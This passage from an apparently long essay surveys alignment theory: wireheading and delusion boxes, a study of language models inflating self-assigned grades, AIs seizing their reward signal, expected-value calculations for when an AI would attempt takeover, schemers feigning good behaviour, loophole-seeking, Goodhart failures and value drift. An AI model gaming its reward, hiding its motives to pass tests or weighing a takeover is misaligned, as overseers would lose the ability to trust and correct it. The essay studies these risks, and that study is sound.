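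The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues will not change its utility function, but they note in a footnote that it might reprogram the chessboard to report victories it has not won. If its goal is to receive a high reward, it can cheat in this way without changing that goal.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this kind of cheating with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change what comes through. A robot that can stick a photograph over its own camera has a crude one. Ring and Orseau asked how four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use it:

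- The reward-seeker sets the box to deliver the maximum reward for ever.
- The goal-seeker, whose goal consists in observing certain things, has the box show it those things if that is quicker than bringing them about.
- The prediction-seeker, which wants to guess its next observation correctly, feeds itself something easy to guess.
- The knowledge-seeker does not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it had written itself.

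Ring and Orseau also worked out how sure the reward-seeker has to be that the box exists. If its average reward without the box is r, it will use the box by the time its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − r). That threshold is about 67 per cent when r = 0.5 and about 91 per cent when r = 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs stronger evidence before it risks using the box.

They compare the box to drugs, but their reward-seeker can still think clearly and keep receiving information about the world. The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving that information.

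The goal-seeker chooses the delusion box because its utility depends only on what it observes, so a convincing picture of paperclips is as good to it as real ones. Its choice therefore doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser would accept the box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's model of its environment instead. Such an agent can predict that the box would show it a million paperclips while the world contained none, and score that plan zero. It needs an accurate model to do this, but any agent needs one to survive.

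It is an empirical question which sort of agent would come out of training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to do simple arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news stories in one sentence. In one version, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. When the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. When the reward came from an outside measure instead, both were about 0.20.

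In another version, the models graded themselves but the grades did not affect their reward. They still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades counted. So some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from the models controlling their own reward. The smaller model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got about 75 per cent of the sums right.

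This is good evidence that training can teach a system to raise its score without doing the work, but weak evidence that the models wanted reward. The training method strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, whether or not the model wanted that reward. Giving oneself a high grade is also a very simple form of cheating, and larger models might resist it or find subtler ways to cheat. The models kept writing bad summaries and giving them high grades until training ended, so getting a high reward did not lead them to stop acting.

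### Would a satisfied agent be harmless?

An agent that has secured a perfect reward signal can still lose it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeker would take control of its reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of their work in The Conversation, explains what the agent would do next.

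In the example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. In the agent's experience, the number on the box has always matched the number the camera read, so the agent cannot tell which of them determines its reward. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent tries to keep the camera reading a 1 for ever, and no observation could convince it that people had cared about the world rather than the camera.

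Showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it takes almost no resources, but asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans might damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make this less likely, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. The argument assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest. Ring and Orseau had reached a related conclusion. In a simplified case where the environment can replace the agent's code, a reward-seeker with a delusion box does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival.

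Smith's stoner might escape this argument. If its new utility function assigns 1 to every outcome, including being switched off, it has nothing to protect. Everitt and colleagues say a hedonistic agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, or might not mind being shut down, but they leave open which conditions lead to each result. To be harmless, then, the stoner must be both blissful and indifferent to losing its bliss.

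One reply to Cohen and colleagues is that even an agent that does mind could settle for modest security. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 a year until something destroys its signal. If h is the yearly risk of that and d is the rate at which the agent discounts the future, the signal is worth roughly 1/(d + h):

| Yearly risk of losing the signal | Value with no discounting | Value with 5% discounting |
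|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 16.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 19.96 |

Suppose the risk is 0.1 per cent, and the agent could cut it to 0.01 per cent by seizing a country's power stations. People would resist, with a 5 per cent chance of destroying the signal at once. The patient agent, which does not discount, expects 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 from attacking and 1,000 from staying put, so it attacks. The impatient agent expects 0.95 × 19.96 ≈ 19.0 from attacking and 19.6 from staying put, so it leaves people alone. But if the chance of losing the signal in the attack fell to 0.1 per cent, attacking would be worth about 19.94, and the impatient agent would attack too. So modest security is enough for the impatient agent only while a fight would be risky or damaging for it. Impatience alone doesn't prevent expansion because, as Bostrom points out, an impatient agent discounts the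 distant downsides of expanding as well as the benefits.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* turns this reply into a proposal. For example, if an AI turns out to want high scores, developers could give it high scores as long as they did not catch it behaving dangerously. This is most promising for the classic reward-seeker described in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which wants a high reward only on the current episode, roughly the task in hand. Such an AI has little reason to build defences that would protect its reward signal far into the future.

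If the developers provide 99 per cent of the best outcome they could cheaply offer, and the AI is 95 per cent sure they will keep doing so, it should rebel only when its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. The proposal accepts that this would not restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. It could also backfire on an AI with mixed motives. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and one-tenth is a wish to rule, satisfying the first may leave the second to determine its behaviour. Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. In the essay's own trial of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own.

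### When are 32 paperclips enough?

Developers might instead give an AI a modest goal from the start. Take Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips, and let its utility be 1 if they exist and meet the specification, and 0 otherwise. A thirty-third paperclip is worthless to it. Once it has made the 32, it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and one more inspection would raise that to 99.99 per cent:

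0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

An agent whose goal has an upper limit can always become a little more certain that it has achieved the goal. If inspecting the paperclips has no downside, the agent should do it. The next inspection might add 0.00009 to its confidence and the one after that 0.000009, but each still has some value. The agent would also have a reason to acquire better microscopes, and guards for the paperclips.

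A small penalty for each inspection changes this. If each inspection lowers utility by 0.001, the agent would lose 0.0001 overall by making another, so it stops. If each lowers utility by 0.0001, the agent makes one more and then stops, because the next would gain only 0.00009. The penalty has to be part of the agent's utility function, so a large electricity bill will not stop an agent whose utility function contains only paperclips.

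Penalising an agent for its actions is useful, but the penalty is hard to set. If making the paperclips carried a penalty of more than 1 in utility, the agent would never start. If the penalty covered only the electricity it used, the agent might threaten people into doing the inspections, because threats use very little electricity. Designers would have to penalise every side effect they minded about, which would again require them to specify human values in detail.

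Another approach is *satisficing*, accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 can stop at 0.999 even if there is no penalty for further inspections. But the rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it chooses. Making 32 paperclips at a desk meets the threshold, and so does seizing a steelworks to make sure of them. Satisficing removes the agent's reason to prefer seizing the steelworks but gives it no reason to avoid doing so. It therefore works best together with a penalty on drastic plans.

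*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests a goal that is easy to satisfy in a different way. The AI would want a tungsten cube to stay on a certain desk, and would discount the future so steeply that half the value lay in the first three years. People could satisfy this goal by leaving the cube alone. The AI might still want guards for the desk, but it would gain much less from them than an agent that cared equally about every century to come.

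### Who keeps an idle machine?

Some AIs might still settle into idleness, but people would be unlikely to keep them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems, and 990 of them discover how to be perfectly content and stop working. The company switches those off and replaces them with copies of the other ten. If the copies inherit whatever kept the ten working, the company will soon have 1,000 working systems again, even though nearly all the original ones went idle.

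Training can do the same thing within a single system. Redwood Research warns that a satisfied AI might "try less hard", and thinks a small amount of further training could plausibly fix this. Developers also have good reason to prevent wireheading, because it leaves them with a useless product at best. If they succeed, a machine that would have harmlessly enjoyed its reward signal will pursue whatever other goal it has. That is an improvement if the goal is good, but could be much worse than idleness if it is not.

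Competition between AIs could have a similar effect even without developers. If most AIs settled into a state of satisfaction, the rest would acquire the resources those AIs had stopped using. The Lebowski theorem is therefore a poor reason to expect safety. It would have to hold for every powerful AI, because a few exceptions could come to control most of the world.

However, an AI doesn't need unlimited ambition to be selected for being active. A company wants an assistant that finishes its tasks, and an assistant can do that while wanting very little. Selection also works only on behaviour that appears while somebody can still replace the system. A reward-seeker might work hard for years because work was its only source of reward, then stop working and trigger the reward directly once it controlled the signal. It would have passed every earlier round of selection, and if nobody could switch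 it off by then, selection could no longer remove it.

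## Do systems that learn from people acquire human-like values?

Developers keep the AIs that keep working and replace the ones that stop, but an AI could work hard for many reasons. Its reasons probably depend on how it learned. Today's language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they might pick up human values along with human knowledge. They might also learn to do what people want, but for reasons no person would share.

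### Do knowledge and values grow together?

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), suggests that learning what is true and learning what is right have a common root. He argues that a baby depends on other people for everything, so she has to learn to predict them. By nine months she can tell from people's behaviour what they are trying to do. She also has to learn that their wishes and beliefs differ from hers, or her predictions will often be wrong. In their second year, children spontaneously try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without being promised a reward. By three or four they object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

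If Railton is right, engineers could not simply add moral sensitivity to a finished intelligence, or remove it without damaging other abilities. He finds suggestive evidence in psychopaths. In the research he cites, they had poor attention and weak impulse control, and were bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves, unlike the coldly brilliant psychopaths of popular culture. People with "Machiavellian" personalities are harder for his view to explain, since they can be clever and successful. Railton replies that they exploit communities that other people have to build and maintain. He draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

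The evidence from psychopaths is weak when applied to machines. A disruption in human brain development could damage both moral feeling and attention, even if neither depends on the other. An infant also needs the goodwill of her carers, whereas a language model gets its training text whether or not it cooperates with anyone. The cars in Railton's example cooperate with one another, but they could do so without caring about pedestrians.

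Dung points out that Railton's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it is about what happens by default. It still conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, because it implies that an immoral superintelligence is unlikely. Dung again answers that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. That is true of a machine that already has some other final goal, but Railton's suggestion is about what a mind comes to care about while it is learning, which Dung's reply does not settle.

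### Values as a guide to what matters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that, in living things, prediction and value are inseparable. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the unpleasant taste is also an implicit prediction that the berry will make it ill. The paper calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject a bad choice before natural selection does so by killing the animal. They also direct the animal's attention to what matters.

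Without some way to filter out what is irrelevant, an intelligent agent would have far too much to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30<sup>60</sup> (about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>) possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. The paper concludes that any real intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant, and that intelligence therefore cannot be separate from values.

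This is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs some values, but it does not show that those values must be human. Chess programs avoid examining every possible game by concentrating on moves that seem likely to win. Winning is the only value they need, and they play far better than any human. A paperclip maximiser could likewise ignore anything irrelevant to paperclips.

According to the paper, language models are unlikely to develop an animal's drives. Animals' desire for dominance comes from competing for food and mates. Developers select AI systems for being useful to people, which is more likely to make the systems slavishly eager to please. On this view, language models have "acquired preferences", learned from text and feedback, but no drives of their own. This is a reason to doubt that they would want power for its own sake. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's argument about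 shared subgoals, since a machine could seek electricity just to finish its task.

The paper also predicts that language models will give ethical answers by default. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model is practically certain not to continue with "a type of motor sport", because hardly anyone writes such things. The paper claims that public documents are highly unlikely to include criminal plans to commit murder or steal property, but crime novels and histories are full of them. To predict the text of a crime novel, a model has to predict both the murderer's and the detective's reasoning. Human text could therefore teach it to imitate human vices as well as virtues.

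### The analogy with evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares draw a much darker lesson from evolution. Natural selection doesn't literally want anything, but it favours whatever leads organisms to leave more descendants. The analogy runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acted on what our ancestors did, whatever their motives were.
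2. Our ancestors did not need to want descendants. A liking for sex and for high-calorie food led to much the same behaviour.
3. Once people had more options, these motives no longer served reproduction so well. People now use condoms and eat ice cream.
4. Training likewise strengthens whatever inner processes lead to highly rated behaviour. An AI may therefore end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce such behaviour during training.
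5. A superintelligence would have many options that it never had in training, and would use them to satisfy those drives.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such an AI would most want a world that is practically worthless to humans, and that a superintelligence could bring it about. Yudkowsky thinks present methods are so crude that an AI's values might roughly match ours in training but favour something wholly different elsewhere. He does not expect a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music.

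Several steps of the analogy are open to dispute. In the November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness before post-training begins, so these concepts are more likely to shape its motives.

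Developers can also test an AI for bad motives. A few well-chosen experiments on our ancestors would have shown that they did not value reproduction for its own sake. Developers can keep training an AI as its circumstances change, whereas natural selection was far too slow to adapt people to the invention of condoms. It is also uncertain how many drives an AI would have. People have many different drives, but training might produce an AI with a single strange goal, such as a distorted version of reward.

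These differences help only if developers can distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good. The analogy rests on a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a mismatch is. It does show that a process can select for one result over a very long time and still produce minds that want something else.

### How many goals fit the same behaviour?

A *counting argument* may seem to support the fourth step of the analogy. An AI's behaviour in training fits many goals besides the one its developers intended, so the AI will probably end up with one of those.

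Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every situation an AI could face, and the AI has to choose between two actions in each. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible situations. If training covers 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, rules fit the training perfectly. Only one of these rules does what the developers want in all 24 remaining situations.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to arguments of this kind in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, because similar reasoning would show that neural networks can never cope with new data. Nearly all the rules that fit a set of training photographs, for example, would misclassify other photographs. But trained networks classify new photographs quite well, so training doesn't pick rules at random. Carlsmith similarly objects that just pointing to all the functions that fit the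 data ignores how well machine learning works in practice.

A defender of the argument can weight the rules instead of counting them. Suppose that training, like AIXI, halves a rule's weight for each extra bit of length. If "tell the truth" takes 20 bits and "say what the raters will approve of" takes 18, the second has four times the weight. Nobody knows the real weights, and they would depend on what the network had already learned. A network that had a concept of honesty would need less adjustment to use it, but it would probably have a concept of approval too. Belrose and Pope therefore show that one reason for expecting alien goals is bad, but not that training produces the intended ones.

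### Knowing a value and holding it

A good predictor of human text probably needs a fairly accurate picture of human values. Railton's surveys of his own students suggest why. He asked them about two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers:

- In one, you can stop the trolley only by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent of students said you should not.
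- In the other, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will follow the same signal, step in front of the trolley and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave.

In both cases a gesture kills one person and saves five, but most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, and few said so about waving. Railton suggests that people answer such questions partly by using their general understanding of people to work out what kind of person would act that way. These were informal classroom polls, but if he is right, a machine that was good at predicting people would also tend to become good at predicting their moral judgements.

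That would not show that the machine shared those judgements. A historian may be able to predict exactly whom a medieval inquisitor would condemn without wanting anyone condemned. *Representing* a value means being able to tell what it favours, while *holding* it means letting it guide one's choices, even when that is inconvenient. Railton suggests that a machine without feelings could respond to other people if it modelled their goals and gave those goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. Learning to predict text could teach a machine to model people's goals, but it is less clear why it would make the machine give them any weight.

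Post-training might give a model human-like values, since it rewards the model for acting on some concepts rather than others. But raters make mistakes. Suppose they prefer the honest answer in 970 of 1,000 training examples and a flattering falsehood in the other 30. A model that was always honest would please them 970 times, while one that said whatever they would approve of would please them 1,000 times. Training would then favour the second model, though both use concepts they could have learned from people. That model would flatter people to win their approval, which is a motive humans readily understand.

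Psychopathy suggests that growing up among people isn't always enough to acquire their values. Psychopaths hear the same language as everyone else, and many know what others consider wrong. Innate drives may explain part of the difference. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for designing a future brain-like AI, but it calls the question of what code would produce good motives unsolved.

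If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training selects among characters that a model has already learned to simulate, developers may not have to build good motives from nothing. An honest character in a story doesn't merely know what honesty is, but also acts on it. Suppose that three of the characters a model could play are an honest assistant, a flatterer and a schemer who behaves well in order to gain power later. Developers then reward ten answers in which the assistant admits a mistake. If training shifted the odds in proportion to how well each character fitted those answers, the result would be:

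| Character | Share at the start | Chance of admitting a mistake | Odds in favour of the honest assistant after ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 30% | 90% | – |
| Flatterer | 10% | 20% | About 10 million to 1 |
| Schemer | 1% | 80% | About 97 to 1 |

The ten answers practically rule out the flatterer, but they only raise the odds against the schemer from 30:1 to about 97:1. If the schemer admitted mistakes exactly as often as the honest assistant, the odds would stay at 30:1 however many such answers the developers rewarded. The developers would then be relying on schemers being rare among the characters the model had learned.

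### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that a safe AI needs human-like motives. He calls a motive human-like if it is built from human concepts, even if no human has it. By that standard, a machine that wants what people call paperclips has a human-like motive, though its values are alien in the sense that people could not see the point of them. Carlsmith worries about a different kind of alien motive, strange drives that correspond to no human concept, and thinks present methods may well produce them.

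How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign AI" for a machine that people would trust to run the whole future without being able to correct it. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI's values would have to be exactly right, because pursuing slightly wrong ones to the extreme could produce a nearly worthless world. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely. These mainly need to reject what he calls "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world.

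This kind of motive is about actions, not long-term outcomes. Someone with a firm rule against lying will refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. She applies the rule to what she is about to do rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI may still be safe, because its concept only has to rule out dangerous actions in the situations it meets. People's concepts also differ a little from one another's. Even if Bob and Sally disagree about whether some far-fetched trick would count as lying, Bob can still be honest in everyday life.

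Image classifiers suggest that AI systems can learn human concepts well enough to apply them to new cases. They are often reliable enough on photographs unlike those in their training, although people can alter pictures to cause mistakes that no human would make. Carlsmith thinks that recognising which actions fit an instruction may not be very different from recognising which photographs contain cats. Creating the most cat-like image possible would be harder, because an extreme search could exploit any small error in the system's concept of a cat.

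He also questions the book's claim that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that can never be satisfied. Even if it does, the rest of its motives might outweigh that one. Suppose that taking over would be worth 20 to an AI, failing would cost it 30, and its dislike of rogue behaviour counts for 5 whether or not it succeeds. If doing nothing scores 0, an attempt scores:

- With a 50 per cent chance of success: 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 − 5 = −10
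- With a 99 per cent chance of success: 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 30 − 5 = 14.5

The AI has the same motives in both cases, but it attempts a takeover only in the second. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about AIs of intermediate capability, whose options people can still restrict. He wants those AIs to help with safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Carlsmith's evidence includes present AIs, which he thinks have been surprisingly easy to get to behave well, even in somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists treated the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI that wanted only reward would also work well for as long as it could not escape human control. This is a fair reply about AIs that understand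 their position, but good behaviour is still weak evidence, since many other faults would have shown up by now.

### An AI that looks for exceptions

A more serious weakness in the comparison with image classifiers is that ordinary photographs are not chosen to fool the classifier, whereas an AI with an ambitious goal may search for plans that its own scruples fail to rule out. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because the AI takes the closest route to its goal that nothing blocks.

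Suppose that schmonesty wrongly permits one in every 10,000 dangerous plans. If the AI considers a single dangerous plan, the chance that schmonesty permits it is 0.01 per cent. If it considers 100,000 of them, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%

A search on this scale makes recognising cats more like the harder task of creating the most cat-like image. A concept that is nearly always right may then offer very little protection.

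Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and notes that human-like motives would not remove it. An AI with perfect human scruples could still look for an honest and lawful way to take over. His best answer is that a well-designed AI might have no separate ambition that conflicts with its scruples. If it pursued a long-term goal only because somebody had told it to, a flaw in its instruction-following might also weaken its pursuit of that goal, making it less useful rather than dangerous. That is plausible for some flaws, but not for one that made the AI neglect "don't break the law" while it still followed "make as much money as possible".

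Scruples that are only about actions may also be easy to get round or discard. *Foom and Doom 2* compares them to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels it may happily let someone else pick them up, and may be glad to lose the disgust if it gets in the way. The essay argues that people's refusal to murder is more robust because they also care about suffering and death. An AI that would not lie, but did not care about the people it might deceive, could build a second AI to lie for it. Carlsmith hopes that a training method good enough to prevent other rogue behaviour would also prevent this.

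Nobody can safely check whether an AI has acquired human-like values. Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the only direct way to find out whether an AI would reject a real opportunity to take over is to give it one. If the AI's motives are alien, its choice is harder to predict, because people cannot work it out by imagining themselves in its place.

Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase an AI's capability only while it has no dangerous options, then test and retrain it at that level before giving it more freedom. This could still fail if the AI behaved well only to pass the tests, and Carlsmith thinks alien drives are one possible cause of such behaviour. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in machines smarter than people, and wants researchers to use earlier AIs to help find a way to avoid this.

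## Would an AI's values stay the same as it grew more capable?

Carlsmith's plan to test an AI at one level of capability before moving to the next works best if the AI's values stay the same after each move. An agent that foresaw a change to its final goal would usually resist it, because the change would make its current goal less likely to be achieved (this is called goal-content integrity). But learning, retraining and competition could change an AI's values without anyone intending it, and the AI and its developers might not notice until afterwards.

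### When the old concepts stop fitting

An AI might discover that its goal refers to things its best theory of the world no longer contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. It cannot tell which plans would achieve its goal until it has translated that goal into the new theory. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, since an agent's ontology is its model of what exists.

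A goal about the agent's own observations, like AIXI's, would avoid the problem, because the possible observations stay the same whatever theory explains them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because such an agent might resort to wireheading. He proposes a way to carry the old goal across:

1. Write each model as a list of possible states, with the probabilities of where each action leads and what the agent would observe.
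2. Match each state in the new model to an old state, or to a mixture of old states.
3. Test the match by translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the result back. It should agree with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in reverse, and compare the predicted observations too.
4. Keep the match with the smallest total disagreement, and give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

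De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five places. The program matched the ends with the ends, and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old ones in the middle:

| Place in the longer corridor | Old place it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal had been the second place from the left |
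|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal de Blanc chose survives perfectly. The last column, derived from his numbers, shows a goal that does not. The agent would count standing in the middle as half a success, though its original goal didn't cover that place. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also preserves only the role a state plays in the model, which may not be why anyone cared about that state.

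A goal about persons could go wrong in the same way if engineers learned to copy and merge minds. Bostrom thinks a population of advanced software agents might work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. Imagine an AI that wants as many people as possible to have a happy year. It can cure 1,000 patients, or run a million identical copies of one contented woman and merge them again at the end:

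| What counts as a person | Cure the patients | Copy the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Each running mind | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each distinct set of experiences | 1,000 | 1 |
| Each original human being | 1,000 | 1 |

The merger would end 999,999 lives by the first rule and none by the other two. Before anyone could copy minds, all three rules gave the same count, so nothing in the AI's training would have favoured one over the others.

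De Blanc himself gives the best reason not to expect disaster. An AI's old and new models of the world describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other. People kept using thermometers after the discovery of quantum physics, for example. The danger is greater when a new technology often produces cases that an old concept never had to cover, as copying minds would.

### From many attachments to a few principles

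An AI could also change its values by learning to treat them as special cases of simpler and broader ones, a process the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization*. Physicists did this with beliefs when they recognised Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral feelings as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

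In Ngo's account, the agent balances simplicity against *conservatism*, its tendency to keep the values it has. Take an assistant with ten separate attachments that need 10 bits of memory each. Nine of them, such as comforting the bereaved and explaining homework patiently, fit the principle "make people feel better", which needs 15 bits. The tenth is a refusal to drug anyone without asking. The assistant could store:

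- All ten attachments: 10 × 10 = 100 bits
- The principle and the refusal: 15 + 10 = 25 bits
- The principle alone: 15 bits

An assistant that put enough weight on conservatism would keep the refusal, but one that cared more about simplicity would drop it and might then approve of secretly sedating unhappy people, which its original attachments ruled out. Ngo points out that once most of an agent's values have merged, any value left over looks disproportionately complicated, so the agent may drop it next.

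Some of the results could be good. Ngo suggests that obedience and human morality might merge into a wish to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. But a liking for emotional connections with people, or for appearing trustworthy, might turn into a wish for influence over them. An AI also might not reconcile its values until a new situation forced it to, just as a politician who promises to govern well may think hard about what to do with power only after winning the election.

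Simplicity can also narrow values. An AI that has learned to acquire resources, and is then trained in an environment where money is the only resource, may end up wanting only money. Ngo thinks this narrowing could sometimes help. If an AI behaved well only to serve a hidden goal that rarely affected its actions, further training might replace that goal with a direct wish to behave well.

Ngo also gives the main reasons to doubt that this process would end in a goal like making paperclips. People rarely systematise their tastes in food, and AIs may systematise their values even less than people do, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than human brains. An AI that cared about its tasks would find the goal of making countless identical molecules as alien as we do, and would hesitate to move towards it. These are good reasons to think extreme simplification unlikely,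 but they are less reassuring about the assistant, which has to lose only one of its ten attachments to become dangerous.

### Why good measures come apart

An AI's values can stay exactly the same and still produce worse results as it gets better at pursuing them. Developers usually train an AI on a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to go with what they value, such as users' ratings for real helpfulness. Say that both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above average, with a correlation of 0.8. The expected helpfulness of an answer is then 0.8 times its rating:

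| Rating | How many answers score higher | Expected helpfulness | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1 in 44 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | About 1 in a billion | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 1.2 |

The shortfall triples, but so does the helpfulness. Anyone would prefer 4.8 to 1.6, so this model by itself is an argument for searching harder. The worry comes from what it omits:

- The correlation may hold only among familiar answers and disappear among strange ones.
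- On a bell curve, huge errors are extremely rare. Real measures may have many more of them.
- Pursuing the proxy can use up what people value, as when an app keeps its users awake to increase the time they spend on it.
- Value may not be a single quantity. An answer could be excellent in nine ways and worthless because of the tenth.

Even a rare error in the ratings is enough to change the result of the calculation. If one answer in a million is worthless but gets a rating of 10, an AI choosing among 44 answers will almost never come across one. An AI choosing among a billion will find about 1,000 of them and pick one, because none of the other answers is likely to score as high.

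Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *An even deeper atheism* under the name *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Where the correlation has vanished, we should expect the highest-rated option to be worth only as much as a random one, and a random arrangement of matter is worth practically nothing to people. The expected value at the extreme is therefore 4.8 if the correlation holds and about 0 if it does not. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says that anyone who uses it needs to explain when and why the correlation would fail.

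### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects such failures at a particular stage of AI progress. He thinks AI systems will at some point begin to work really well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the systems' alignment, the fit between their goals and the ones developers intended, will not extend to these areas. In a later post, he adds that the turn will probably break many of the properties that had kept a system aligned until then.

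Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, explains why an AI's abilities might extend further than its values. When an AI has a wrong belief, "reality hits back". If it misjudges how fast a virus spreads, its forecasts fail and it can correct them. But if it has learned to care about patients' ratings rather than their health, its forecasts can all be right, so it has no similar reason to change what it cares about.

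*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out the best objection, which is that alignment generalises further than capabilities rather than the reverse. One reason this might be true is that judging is often easier than doing. Most people could not run a hospital, but they can tell that it should not leave patients in corridors. An AI might likewise recognise cruelty in situations it couldn't yet handle.

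The review partly reconciles the two sides by noting that they make different assumptions about autonomy and supervision, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. While people supervise an AI, they can correct its values, much as failed forecasts correct its beliefs. An AI that worked alone for years would still see its forecasts fail, but nobody would tell it that it had become callous. If that is right, the danger depends on how much the AI works unsupervised as well as on how capable it is, and developers can limit its unsupervised work as long as they can understand what it is doing.

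### Handing goals to a successor

A more capable AI may be an entirely new system that an earlier AI helped to build. Bostrom considers what ought to be an easy case, in which engineers create an AI by copying a human brain in detail. The AI might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent, but he warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them. An AI that designs a new kind of mind cannot simply copy its motives across. Like its own developers, it has to find a way to give a new system the goals it intends, and it may have no written statement of its own goals to work from.

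Small errors could add up like the flaws in a photocopy of a photocopy. Imagine that each new version differs from the last by one unit, on some scale of how far apart two sets of values are. After 100 versions:

- If the errors go in random directions, the typical distance from the original is √100 = 10 units.
- If they all go the same way, perhaps towards pleasing whoever checks the work, the distance is 100 units.
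- If every designer compares the new version with the original and not with the latest copy, the distance stays at about 1 unit.

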